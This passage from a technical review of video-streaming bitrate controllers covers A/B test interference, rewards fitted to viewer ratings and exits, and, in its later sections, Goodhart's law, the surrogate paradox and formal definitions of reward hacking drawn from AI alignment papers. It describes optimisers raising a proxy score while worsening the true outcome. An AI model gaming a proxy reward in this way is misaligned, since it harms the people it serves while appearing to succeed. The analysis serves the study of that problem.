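To find out why, Spang and colleagues used two very similar links between Netflix and one internet provider, both congested every evening. They capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other, for five days and about 14 million sessions. Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower speeds than uncapped ones. But capped sessions on the mostly capped link had 12% higher speeds than uncapped sessions on the mostly uncapped link. For the few uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link, speeds were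 16% higher, since they could use the freed capacity without being capped themselves.

The ordinary tests also failed to detect a 10% reduction in video start time, because capped and uncapped viewers on the same link benefited alike. They were roughly right on some other measures, such as sessions with stalls, which fell by 15% in the ordinary tests and 18% in the comparison between links. Spang and colleagues think the true reduction is 20% to 30%, because the mostly capped link had more stalls to begin with.

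An ordinary A/B test compares sessions using a new controller with sessions using the old one while both controllers are in use. A service deciding whether to adopt the new controller needs to know how viewing would change if every session switched to it. If μ_T(p) and μ_C(p) are the average outcomes with the new and old controllers when a share p of sessions uses the new one, the test measures μ_T(p) − μ_C(p), but the decision depends on μ_T(1) − μ_C(0). These two differences are equal only if neither group affects the other.

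This is probably a minor problem for Puffer's results. Sixty streams at the highest bitrate use about 3% of its server's 10-gigabit connection, and its viewers are spread across the United States, so few of them compete with each other. It could matter more for Facebook, Kuaishou and Amazon, which may account for a noticeable share of the traffic on some networks. ABRL's higher bitrates, for example, could have slowed some sessions in the comparison group and made ABRL look slightly better than it was. A controller that saves data could instead look worse than it is, and a service might reject it after a small test even though everyone would benefit from its wider use.

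Spang and colleagues recommend switching nearly all viewers on a network between the old and new systems on randomly chosen days. When they reconstructed such a test from their data on the two links, its estimates were close to those from the full comparison. A before-and-after comparison was less reliable because people watch differently at weekends.

But each day then counts as roughly one observation, however many people watched. Suppose a network's average viewing time varies by 2% from day to day for unrelated reasons. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting a gain of 0.2%, the size ABRL reported, would take about 1,600 days with each controller, while detecting a 5% gain like the one at Prime Video would take about three. A service could shorten the test by running it on many separate networks at once.

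## Does a reward fitted to viewers' ratings or behaviour do better?

A service can't choose a formula's weights by testing every set on live viewers, because a single comparison may need months of viewing. Researchers have instead fitted rewards to existing data, either people's ratings of clips or logs of when people leave. These rewards predict viewers' responses better than hand-set formulas do. But in one direct comparison, training on the reward that best predicted ratings produced a worse controller than training on a simpler reward.

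### Fitting the weights to ratings

Comyco, the controller that learns by imitating a planner, was an early case. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Comyco*, kept the linear formula but measured quality with VMAF and gave rises and falls in quality separate weights. They estimated all four weights by linear regression on the 450 rated clips of WaterlooSQoE-III:

$$\text{QoE} = 0.847\sum q_n - 28.8\sum T_n + 0.298\sum \text{rises} - 1.061\sum \text{falls}$$

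Here qₙ is the VMAF of chunk n and Tₙ is its stall time in seconds. The formula's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.787, versus 0.714 for MPC's formula and 0.626 for Pensieve's. Huang and colleagues had modest hopes for the formula because they wanted a workable controller more than a convincing measure of experience.

After retraining on the fitted formula, Pensieve beat RobustMPC by 3.5%, compared with 10.5% on the old linear formula. The Comyco paper concludes that a score based on real ratings is harder to raise. That may be true, but percentage leads on two different formulas are not comparable. Comyco beat Pensieve by 5% to 10% over real mobile, Wi-Fi and international connections. Those scores also came from the fitted formula, so they don't show whether viewers would have noticed the difference.

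### Learning from pairs of clips

People use rating scales very differently. In WaterlooSQoE-IV, the 2020 collection of 1,350 rated clips, ratings for some clips ranged from 0 to 100. In *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore built Jade, a controller whose reward uses only the order in which the same person ranked two clips. They borrowed the idea from the training of chatbots on human preferences.

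For clips i and j, let a be 1 if the viewer rated i higher, −1 if they rated j higher and 0 for a tie. If r is the reward's score for a clip, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(a\,(r_i - r_j)\big) + (1-|a|)\,(r_i - r_j)^2, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the viewer's preferred clip scores one point more than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point less, so training pushes the two scores into the viewer's order. For a tie, the first part of the loss is constant and the second part pulls the scores together.

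Huang and colleagues trained two rewards this way. One is a linear formula with the same four ingredients as Comyco's. The other is a small neural network that receives the VMAF, bitrate and stall time of the last seven chunks. They measured how often each reward put a pair in the same order as the viewer:

| Reward | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| MPC's and Pensieve's formulas | 61% |
| P.1203 | 64.9% |
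| KSQI | 66.7% |
| Comyco's formula | 67.0% |
| Linear formula fitted to pairs | 67.3% |
| Clips' mean opinion scores | 72.2% |
| Neural network fitted to pairs | 75.5% |

Switching from averages to pairs hardly helped the linear formula, which beat Comyco's by only 0.3 percentage points. This makes sense because everyone on a given device rated the same clips, so a generous viewer raised all the averages alike and left their order much the same. Most of the improvement came from the network's ability to represent relationships that a weighted sum cannot.

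The network even beat the mean opinion scores. It can't have done so by learning individual tastes, because, like them, it gives each clip a single score for all viewers. Part of its lead may come from how ties were counted. A tie counted as correct if the two scores were within 5% of each other, and training had pulled the scores of tied clips together.

The test may also have been too easy. Huang and colleagues used 5.77 million pairs for training and 1.44 million for testing, almost exactly four to one. Setting aside a fifth of the clips would have given a ratio of about sixteen to one. They probably split the pairs at random instead, in which case the network was tested on clips that also appeared in its training pairs.

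### What the fitted weights imply

The linear formula for Jade published by Huang and colleagues in 2023 has a sign error. It subtracts the stall term but gives the stall weight as −0.215, which would award points for stalling, yet Huang and colleagues report that the formula's score falls steadily as stalls get longer. *Progressive Learning with Human Feedback for Personalized Adaptive Video Streaming* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), whose writers include two of Jade's designers, lists the same weight in a plain sum, where −0.215 is a penalty.

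The scale needs care too. If VMAF ran from 0 to 100, one second of stalling would cost less than half a point of VMAF on a single chunk. The weights look sensible only if VMAF runs from 0 to 1. On that reading, these are the exchange rates, in VMAF points on one chunk, with a chunk at Pensieve's top bitrate counted as 100:

| Event | Pensieve's linear version | Comyco | Jade's linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
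| One second of stalling | −100 | −34 | −40 |
| Quality rises by 10 points | −10 | +3.5 | −2.4 |
| Quality falls by 10 points | −10 | −12.5 | −25.6 |

The two fits used different datasets and methods, but they agree fairly well on stalls, and both penalise falls in quality much more than rises. An engineer who followed these laboratory ratings would cut Pensieve's stall penalty by more than half. Exit rates from short videos on Kuaishou would instead justify raising it many times over, because a stall there outweighs roughly a hundred chunks of better picture. Fitting the weights doesn't settle whether the controller should aim for higher ratings or fewer exits.

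### A better predictor that trained a worse controller

Jade's neural network sometimes gives a higher score when stalls get longer, a flaw that its accuracy on pairs doesn't reveal. This happens with VMAF held at 10, a very poor picture, and something similar happens at a VMAF of 80 when the stall lasts about 0.8 seconds. The linear formula doesn't have this flaw because its penalty grows by the same amount with each additional second of stalling.

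Huang and colleagues first used the network as RobustMPC's objective. Video then stalled for 11.47% of the time, equivalent to almost seven minutes per hour and nearly twice as much as when the planner used the linear formula.

They also trained two versions of Jade by reinforcement learning, one on each reward. The version trained only on the neural reward stalled 4.1% of the time. Its average score under that same neural reward was 21% lower than that of the version trained on the linear formula.

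The controller got a low neural score, the measure it was trained to maximise, so it had not found a way to score well while annoying viewers. The reward's errors seem to have kept training from finding a good policy. This result does not show whether a controller that did maximise the score would have annoyed viewers.

For example, suppose a half-trained controller shows a blurred picture, stalls for one second at a time and scores 20. Stalling for two seconds would raise the score to 22, and stalling for half a second would lower it to 19. Smooth playback of a sharp picture would score 90, but reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps, so it may lengthen the stalls and never reach smooth playback. The linear formula might give the best playback only 70, but its score rises with every step towards that playback.

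Accuracy on rated clips is a poor predictor of this problem, because an untrained controller performs much worse than the five that produced the clips. The network had few examples of such poor playback to learn from, and its errors early in the controller's training matter most because they determine what the controller learns next.

### Moving from one reward to the other

Jade's remedy is to begin with the linear reward and shift towards the neural one as the policy settles:

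$$\text{QoE}^* = \omega\,\text{QoE}_{\text{linear}} + (1-\omega)\,\text{QoE}_{\text{neural}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{-\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)}{\log 6}$$

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gives to bitrate a, one of six, and ω is averaged over a simulated session. When all six bitrates are equally likely, ω is 1 and only the linear reward counts. If the policy gives one bitrate a 90% chance and the others 2% each, ω is about 0.27, so the neural reward has most of the weight. The training target is a policy that favours one bitrate even more strongly, which leaves the linear reward with about 6% of the weight.

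By then the controller should mostly produce ordinary playback, where the neural network's scores are more reliable. Jade also trains more often on the network recordings where its policy's choices are least certain, which keeps the linear reward in use where the controller still has most to learn. In simulation, changing gradually between the two rewards gave a neural score about 25% higher than training on either one alone.

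However, a policy's uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether the playback is unfamiliar. A controller can choose with high confidence in a situation that none of the rated clips contained, and the formula for ω would then favour the neural reward where its errors are likely. Checking how closely each simulated session resembles the rated clips would be a more direct safeguard.

### Jade's wins have no viewers behind them

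Jade scored about 29% higher than Pensieve and RobustMPC on recordings of slow mobile connections. All of its published results come from simulation. The scores came from the same neural network that served as Jade's reward, and no one rated the sessions Jade produced.

On faster connections, Jade scored 36% higher than RobustMPC, yet its picture quality was only 0.2% better and its stalling and quality changes were only 1% to 2% lower. Huang and colleagues argue that the timing of stalls and changes matters to people, and that simple totals miss it. This is possible, since viewers in the 2020 study did care about order. But the gap could also come from quirks in the scoring network that Jade had learned to fit and RobustMPC had not. On the same recordings, three simple rules that don't optimise any experience score came within 3% of Jade.

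On the slow recordings, no other controller tested had both a better picture and less stalling than Jade. This is some reassurance that Jade's score from the network didn't come at the expense of everything else. But no controller beat Pensieve, Comyco or BOLA on both measures either, so the result doesn't show that Jade was better than they were.

The network was also trained on half-minute clips but then used to score much longer videos, through a moving window of seven chunks. Peroni and Gorinsky warn that a controller can go wrong by relying on an experience model validated in different settings.

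In the 2020 study by Duanmu and colleagues, viewers rated RDOS, which was trained on a more constrained reward called KSQI, highest of five controllers. KSQI orders only 66.7% of pairs correctly in Jade's comparison, but its rules prevent it from scoring a longer stall higher than a shorter one.

### Ruling out rewards for stalling

Jiang and colleagues built a similar rule into a neural network in 2025. Their system, Q+, learns a separate reward for each viewer from ratings given over several sessions. The network's score can never rise because of more stalling or fall because a whole stretch of video is lifted to a higher quality with the same ups and downs. The network can still learn how much a viewer minds changes in quality.

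The rule holds because the stall times enter the network with a minus sign and every weight on the path from them to the final score must be zero or positive. A longer stall can then only reduce the score or leave it unchanged, however training adjusts the weights.

Q+ also learns from the size of a preference. If someone rates three clips 90, 40 and 20, the gaps are 50 and 20, so Q+ can learn that the first preference was stronger. It counts ratings less than 10 points apart as ties, and two preferences as equally strong if their gaps differ by less than 20. It compares clips only within a session. When people rated the same clip in two sessions, their numbers often shifted a lot, but the order of the clips mostly held. This shift is a better argument for using pairs than the differences between viewers, because a service that collects ratings over months can't rely on each viewer to keep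 using the same scale.

The personal rewards ordered 89% of each viewer's pairs correctly, compared with 71% for Jade's linear formula. An ordinary neural network trained the same way also reached 89%, and it predicted more accurately which preference was stronger. But using it as the reward in place of the constrained network reduced the controllers' final scores more than any other change Jiang and colleagues tried. As with Jade, accuracy on rated clips did not show which reward would train the better controller.

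That test favoured the constrained network, though. Jiang and colleagues needed far more ratings than people could supply, so they simulated eight viewers with constrained networks fitted to real people's ratings. This gave a learner of the same design an advantage in imitating them. Q+ overtook the other controllers after only 15 ratings per viewer, but this is less impressive because the simulated viewers were perfectly consistent, and 15 ratings from a real person would be much noisier.

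Designers still have to set some trade-offs themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation for Quality of Experience Optimization in Real-Time Video Communication* (2025) describes a reward for video calls that combines a model of sound quality with a model of picture quality. A single adjustable number sets how much each counts, so an engineer must decide how much frozen or blurred video to accept in exchange for a clearer voice.

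### When a stall happens during the goal

Every reward described so far treats a stall the same whether it interrupts a goal or a throw-in. In *SENSEI*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2020) put a one-second stall at different points in a 25-second football clip and asked people recruited online to rate the results. The best version scored over 40% higher than the worst, in which the stall interrupted the goal. They repeated the test with 16 videos and three kinds of fault, and in 21 of the 48 resulting series of clips, moving the fault changed the rating by more than 40%.

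The moments that were sensitive to one kind of fault tended to be sensitive to the others too. SENSEI can therefore give each chunk a single weight:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, q_i$$

where qᵢ is KSQI's score for chunk i and wᵢ is how sensitive viewers are at that point. To estimate the weights, SENSEI first places a one-second stall at every chunk in turn and has ten people rate each version. It then collects more ratings for the chunks whose weights are well above or below average.

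With these weights, SENSEI's controller can move playback problems to a less important moment. If scenery has a weight of 0.5 and the goal that follows has a weight of 2, a one-second stall during the scenery is penalised a quarter as much as one during the goal. The controller may even pause playback on purpose for one or two seconds, while the buffer still holds video, to buffer more before the goal.

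SENSEI's evidence is stronger than Jade's because people rated the playback that SENSEI's controllers produced. In one test, two planners knew all future network speeds and differed only in their objective. Viewers rated the sessions planned with the weights 22% to 52% higher than those planned with plain KSQI. In a more realistic comparison, SENSEI's average gain was 15.1%. Zhang and colleagues had retrained Pensieve and Fugu on KSQI for that comparison, so the gain can't come from replacing a poor picture measure. In a separate simulation, the weights appeared to contribute more than the deliberate pauses.

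The raters were watching for faults, and after each clip had to confirm what they had seen. People absorbed in a match might react more strongly to a badly timed stall, or forgive it more readily once the goal has been scored. We could find out by studying people as they watch at home.

Cost limits where a service can use the method. Ratings cost about $31 per minute of video, or nearly $3,800 for a two-hour film. That is a small expense for a popular film, but prohibitive for most clips uploaded to a short-video platform. SENSEI also can't help with live sport, because nobody can rate the footage in advance. When Jia and colleagues designed a controller for Kuaishou in 2025, they left content out because analysing it would take too much computing.

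### Different weights for different people

SENSEI gives every viewer the same weights. Ruyi, described in *Adaptive Bitrate with User-level QoE Preference for Video Streaming* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2022), varies them by person. In a study with 90 people, Zuo and colleagues found that an average viewer could not represent everyone.

Ruyi predicts how each available bitrate would affect quality, stalling and quality changes, then applies the viewer's own weights to those predictions. Suppose a lower bitrate offers 1.85 points of quality with no stall, and a higher one offers 4.3 points with a half-second stall. For a viewer who would give up 3 points to avoid a second of stalling, the higher bitrate scores 2.8, so Ruyi chooses it. For a viewer who would give up 6 points, it scores only 1.3, so Ruyi chooses the lower bitrate.

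Ruyi needs only a new set of weights for a new viewer, because its predictions stay the same. Pensieve would need retraining, since its network contains both the predictions and the preferences. In simulation, Ruyi raised experience scores by up to 65%. People who watched its playback on a test system also rated it above the other controllers, which is more useful evidence.

However, someone has to collect each viewer's preferences. According to Jiang and colleagues, earlier methods needed each person to rate at least 50 clips and give more than 25 minutes of their time. Few viewers would do that much for a slightly better picture.

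### Tuning a controller to when people leave

LingXi, the system that Jia and colleagues tested on Kuaishou, learns from viewers' exits instead of ratings. It keeps the service's existing controller and adjusts how cautious it is for each viewer. In the trial, the controller was HYB, which picks the highest bitrate at which the download should take less than β times the buffer.

Suppose the buffer holds 5 seconds and the network delivers 1,500 kbps. With β at 0.7, a download may take up to 3.5 seconds, so HYB can fetch a four-second chunk at 1,200 kbps on Pensieve's ladder. With β at 0.6, the limit is 3 seconds and HYB drops to 750 kbps. A lower β means fewer stalls but a worse picture.

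LingXi chooses β by predicting when the viewer will leave. After a stall, a neural network estimates the chance of leaving from recent bitrates and network speeds, the viewer's past stalls, and how recently a stall made them leave. For picture quality and quality changes, LingXi uses averages over all viewers, because their effects on one person are too small to distinguish from the effect of boredom with a video.

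LingXi then tests values of β in simulated playback. It draws future network speeds from a normal distribution fitted to recent ones and lets HYB choose the bitrates. Before each chunk, the simulated viewer leaves with the predicted probability. The predicted exit rate for that β is the number of exits divided by the number of chunks watched. Bayesian optimisation, which Facebook also used to choose ABRL's weights, picks the next value to try. LingXi then gives HYB the value with the lowest predicted exit rate.

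Since stalls are rare, LingXi starts a search only after two stalls. It skips the simulations when the connection is so fast that a stall is very unlikely. An active user therefore needs at most one or two searches a day.

### Why LingXi doesn't optimise its predictor directly

A controller could run the exit predictor before every download and choose the bitrate with the lowest predicted risk. Jia and colleagues rejected this partly because running the predictor takes hundreds of times more computing than an ordinary bitrate choice. They also thought such a controller would be unreliable because people behave unpredictably and each choice has delayed effects. Adjusting HYB keeps its built-in protection against stalls.

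That protection limits the harm from a faulty prediction. If the predictor mistakenly treated stalls as harmless, LingXi might raise β too far. But as long as β stays below 1, HYB still rejects any chunk predicted to arrive after the buffer runs out. The version of Jade trained only on the neural reward had no such limit, because training could change every choice the controller made.

A search over one number also can't make full use of the predictor when it is right. For example, if a viewer will tolerate a stall early in a session but not late, a single β can't reflect that difference until the next search.

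### Ten days on Kuaishou

For the first five days of the trial, two groups of viewers both used the existing controller with its usual fixed β. Their watch times stayed within 0.06% of each other. LingXi then took over β for one group, which included about 30 million daily users, and the researchers compared the groups for another five days. Subtracting the earlier difference between the groups gave these changes:

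| Outcome | Change with LingXi | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.146% | 0.043 points |
| Stall time | −1.287% | 0.103 points |
| Average bitrate | +0.103% | 0.015 points |

Watch time rose on all five days, by between 0.08% and 0.28%. The standard error implies a true average gain of roughly 0.05% to 0.25%. For a typical user watching about two hours a day, the average measured gain of 0.146% is 11 seconds. Across the group, that equals the viewing of about 45,000 extra users. Viewers with connections below 2,000 kbps benefited most, with up to 15% less stalling.

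LingXi removed 1.3% of stall time and added 11 seconds of daily viewing per user, which is more than the reduction in stalling can easily explain. On the earlier estimate of 0.15 stalls per user per day, removing every stall would add only 54 seconds, even if each departure prevented kept the viewer watching for another hour.

LingXi may have prevented the stalls that mattered most by protecting only impatient viewers. Smoother sessions may also have brought people back to the app more often, which wouldn't show up in a count of immediate departures. The estimate of 0.15 stalls a day is also rough. The gain is probably real, but the trial doesn't show what caused it.

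### Is it the viewer or the connection?

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from learning people's tastes. LingXi chose lower values of β on slow connections, where stalls are more likely, and higher values on fast ones. A system that set β from network speed alone, ignoring exits, might have achieved part of the improvement. The trial compared LingXi only with a fixed β, so it can't separate the effect of learning tastes from the effect of adjusting to network speed.

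Some evidence suggests that taste played a part. Among people with more than ten stalls in a day, those who left more often after stalls tended to get a lower β, with daily correlations between −0.23 and −0.52. Jia and colleagues also describe one viewer whose β fell from 0.9 to 0.7 after they left during several brief stalls in a row, then rose to 0.8 when they sat through longer ones.

Before the trial, Jia and colleagues ran simulations of viewers who left after a set number of stalls or seconds of stalling. When the linear formula's weights were changed for everyone at once, the average share of videos watched to the end stayed between 7.3% and 7.6%. Tuning the weights to each viewer raised it to 10.9%. The simulated viewers left only because of stalls, which is the ideal case for LingXi. Real viewers leave mostly for other reasons, and the gain in the live trial was correspondingly small.

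Other work on personal models also suggests fairly small benefits. *DIGITWISE* (2025) predicts what share of a video someone will watch, and using information about the individual viewer reduced its prediction error by at most 5.8%. *Enabling Personalized Video Quality Optimization with VidHoc* (2022) reports a four-month pilot, with only fifteen users, of a system that learns each new viewer's preferences within a few sessions. Jia and colleagues object that this approach learns by interfering with playback, for instance by limiting bandwidth, so new viewers get worse service during that period.

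## Why can a formula and the outcome it stands for come apart under optimisation?

A formula can agree with viewers across a large collection of recordings and still lead a controller to make poor choices, because the controller looks for the sessions that score highest rather than drawing them at random from that collection. Statisticians, medical researchers and AI researchers have each explained how such a search can go wrong, and the streaming evidence fits some of their explanations much better than others.

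### What a correlation of 0.32 promises

In the 2020 rating study by Duanmu and colleagues, MPC's linear formula had a correlation of 0.32 with viewers' ratings. Suppose that scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, which is the bell curve extended to two quantities. If a clip scores z standard deviations above average and ρ is the correlation, then

$$E[\text{rating} \mid \text{score} = z] = \rho z$$

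with the rating also in standard deviations above its average. A clip one standard deviation better on the formula should therefore be 0.32 standard deviations better in rating. If ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be about 5 points.

The top scorer out of 100 random clips would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the formula, but only 0.8 above average in rating. For the top scorer out of 10,000, the figures would be 3.9 and 1.2. Anyone who took the scores at face value would expect three times the real benefit. Even so, choosing the top scorer from a larger set would never lower the expected rating.

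Real ratings don't follow this model closely. A joint normal distribution with a linear correlation of 0.32 has a rank correlation of 0.31, whereas the study found 0.54. The formula's errors may also not be normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a proxy as the goal plus an error, and finds that normal errors do little harm. But if huge errors are common enough compared with huge values of the goal, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the options with the highest proxy scores.

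The linear formula has some protection against that. A session scores highest when it plays at the top bitrate with no stalls or quality changes, which viewers would like too. Disagreements between the formula and viewers matter when the network is too slow for such a session and the controller has to give something up. This fits the 2020 study, in which RDOS had its largest advantage over the other controllers on slow connections.

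Limits like network speed can also undo a correlation. Garrabrant's essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* takes the joint normal model and allows only points within a fixed distance of the average. Choosing the point with the highest proxy value from a small sample tends to give a good value of the goal too, but with a large enough sample, the chosen point ends up at the edge, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average.

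### When a better score means a worse session

The 0.32 comes from comparing clips that differ in network, video, screen and controller, but a new controller changes only the choice of bitrates. On a fast connection, almost any controller gets a high score and a high rating, so connection speed alone can produce a strong correlation between the two.

The following example reuses two five-chunk sessions from earlier, scored with Pensieve's linear formula. The ratings are invented.

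| Connection | Controller | Playback | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Old | 1.85 Mbps, no stall | 9.25 | 60 |
| Slow | New | 4.3 Mbps, 2.5 s stall | 10.75 | 50 |
| Fast | Old | 4.3 Mbps, no stall | 21.5 | 80 |
| Fast | New | 4.3 Mbps, no stall | 21.5 | 80 |

If half the viewers have slow connections, the new controller raises the average score from 15.4 to 16.1 and lowers the average rating from 70 to 65. Yet the correlation between score and rating across the four sessions is 0.93.

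Medical statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a quick measurement that stands in for a slow outcome such as death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Patients with these irregularities were more likely to die of heart disease, so regulators approved the drug, but later trials linked it to more cardiac deaths.

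A surrogate can mislead even when it causes better outcomes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two groups of patients. For 70% of patients, the treatment raises the chance of a good surrogate result from 2% to 99%, but the result hardly affects their health. For the other 30%, the result almost entirely determines their health, and the treatment lowers the chance of a good one from 98% to 79%. On average, the treatment improves the surrogate by 62 percentage points and a good surrogate result improves the outcome by 30 points, but the treatment makes the outcome worse by 5 points.

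A streaming controller could raise its formula score while making the experience worse for viewers. It could send more bits to phones whose screens are too small to show the difference, while adding a few stalls for people who leave at the first one.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting a risky surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome by some route other than the surrogate? Might something else cause both? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? All three problems are quite possible with the linear formula, because a controller can break one stall into five without changing the score, connection speed affects both score and rating, and viewers differ in what they notice.

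*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that together rule out the paradox. One is that treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. In streaming, viewers would have to like the new controller's sessions at least as much as the old controller's sessions with the same formula score, a condition that a correlation doesn't test.

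No field trial has shown a clear surrogate paradox in streaming. Chance could explain why MPC had a high score but short sessions in Puffer's 2019 trial, and Kuaishou's trial, published in 2025, was too insensitive to show whether one occurred.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms.

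Regressional failure happens whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure, because the winner tends to have an error in its favour as well as real merit. The 5.91% rise in viewing on Prime Video, the largest of three results, is probably an example. Regressional failure reduces the benefit without reversing it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that the option with the highest proxy value is still the one expected to be best.

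In extremal failure, optimisation leads to situations where the usual relationship between the formula and the outcome no longer holds. A simplified formula may work well for ordinary sessions and badly for others. RobustMPC's repeated stalling to keep quality steady is a good example. Jade's neural reward, which sometimes rewarded longer stalls, is a less clear example, because the controller trained on that reward alone also scored poorly on it.

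Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, sharpening a frame can raise its VMAF score without improving the viewer's experience. Causal failure can also occur when the proxy and the goal share a cause. In viewing logs, a fast connection leads to both high bitrates and long sessions, but raising the bitrate on a slow connection doesn't make it fast. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the link between formula scores and viewing disappears when a controller raises the score on the same connections.

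Adversarial failure requires someone with a different goal who benefits from distorting the measure. No such case is on record for a bitrate controller, whose only aim is the one its designers gave it. The nearest case involves video encoders such as libaom, which has a VMAF mode. Developers whose products compete on VMAF have a reason to raise the score by any means. This is only partly a distortion, since some viewers like a sharper picture.

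### What happens to the things a formula leaves out?

The linear formula omits start-up delay and data use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that such omissions can be disastrous under certain conditions. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine then optimises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes until the proxy can rise no further.

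Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can be negative and the system starts with the values below.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
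|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and everything else that matters is plentiful. Past the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, which may be tolerable if that minimum isn't very bad. Their stronger result, that utility falls below any chosen level, also requires an omitted attribute that can get bad enough and, roughly, diminishing returns, so that no amount of the included attributes can make up for the loss.

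Start-up delay fits the trade-off but not the stronger result. On a 1,500 kbps connection, a first chunk at 1,200 kbps takes 3.2 seconds to arrive and one at 4,300 kbps takes 11.5. If the initial wait doesn't count as a stall and the controller plays 1,200 kbps from then on, Pensieve's linear formula gives both choices the same total, because the 3.1 extra points for the higher-bitrate chunk equal the smoothness penalty for the drop. A controller would have no reason to avoid the longer wait, but it can't make the wait longer than a first chunk at the highest bitrate takes to arrive.

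Data use is a better example when the viewer has a monthly allowance. On a fast connection, the controller goes to the highest bitrate and stays there, so 10 gigabytes last about 5 hours on Pensieve's bitrate ladder. The same allowance would last 33 minutes on the ladder that Luo and colleagues used in 2025, which rises to 40 Mbps. The highest bitrate still limits the harm, but a taller ladder raises that limit. Leaving data use out of the formula doesn't harm viewers with unlimited data.

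Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding fixed the attributes that the proxy omits or letting people revise the proxy before optimisation has changed things too much. Qin's controllers come close to the first remedy because they kept to a quality the user had chosen, and a quality target also limits data use.

### Two weighted sums with different weights

A formula with every attribute can still have the wrong weights. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if any two policies exist such that the proxy prefers one and the true reward prefers the other:

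$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

J is the average total reward a policy earns. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, when every possible policy is available, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. An example with a policy that involves chance shows why. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policy is worst and which is best, and both are scaled so that the worst earns 0 and the best earns 10. A third policy earns 6 on the proxy and 4 on the true reward. A fourth policy tosses a coin before each session to choose between the best and the worst, so it averages 5 on both. Switching from the fourth policy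 to the third raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, which makes the proxy hackable.

For two streaming formulas with the same terms, this means one can safely stand in for the other only if their weights are in the same proportions. In the slow-connection sessions above, going from 1.85 to 4.3 Mbps adds 12.25 points of quality and 2.5 seconds of stalling, or 4.9 points per second of stalling. A formula that subtracts 4.3 points per second scores the change as a gain, while one that subtracts 6 scores it as a loss. With enough policies to choose from, there will always be a trade whose points per second fall between two different stalling weights.

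A proxy can more easily agree with the true reward when there are fewer policies to rank. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy the true ranking. A formula might therefore rank the five controllers in a trial correctly but still reward the wrong ones when a training program can choose among thousands of others.

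Being hackable doesn't mean doing much harm, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. For a wrong stall weight, a short calculation gives a limit. Suppose the formula uses weight μ, the viewer's true weight is μ*, and the best policies under the two weights stall for T and T* seconds. The viewer then loses at most

$$|\mu - \mu^*| \times |T - T^*|$$

With weights of 4.3 and 6 and a 2.5-second difference in stall time between the two policies, the limit is 4.25 points, and the actual loss in the example is 2.75. When stalls are so rare that the policies differ by a tenth of a second, the limit falls to 0.17 points. The limit would be much higher if the true weight were about a hundred times the formula's, as Kuaishou's exit rates suggest.

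Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a service would worry about. It occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some existing policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the existing one. In the 2020 viewer test, viewers rated Pensieve's clips below those of the simple buffer-based rule. This counts as reward hacking if ratings are the true reward and the formula correlates with them under that rule. It doesn't prove that the formula was to blame, because FastMPC optimised for the same formula and beat the buffer-based rule.

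### Checking a reward before training on it

Some faults in a reward can be found without training a system on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. One check compares how the reward ranks outcomes with a ranking that nearly everyone shares. Of the nine rewards for which they could make the calculation, seven scored a drive that crashed halfway higher than leaving the car parked.

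Another check uses gambles. Take a safe option B, a risky option that ends well (C) and the same option ending badly (A). The reward G is indifferent between B and the gamble when the chance of success, p, satisfies

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

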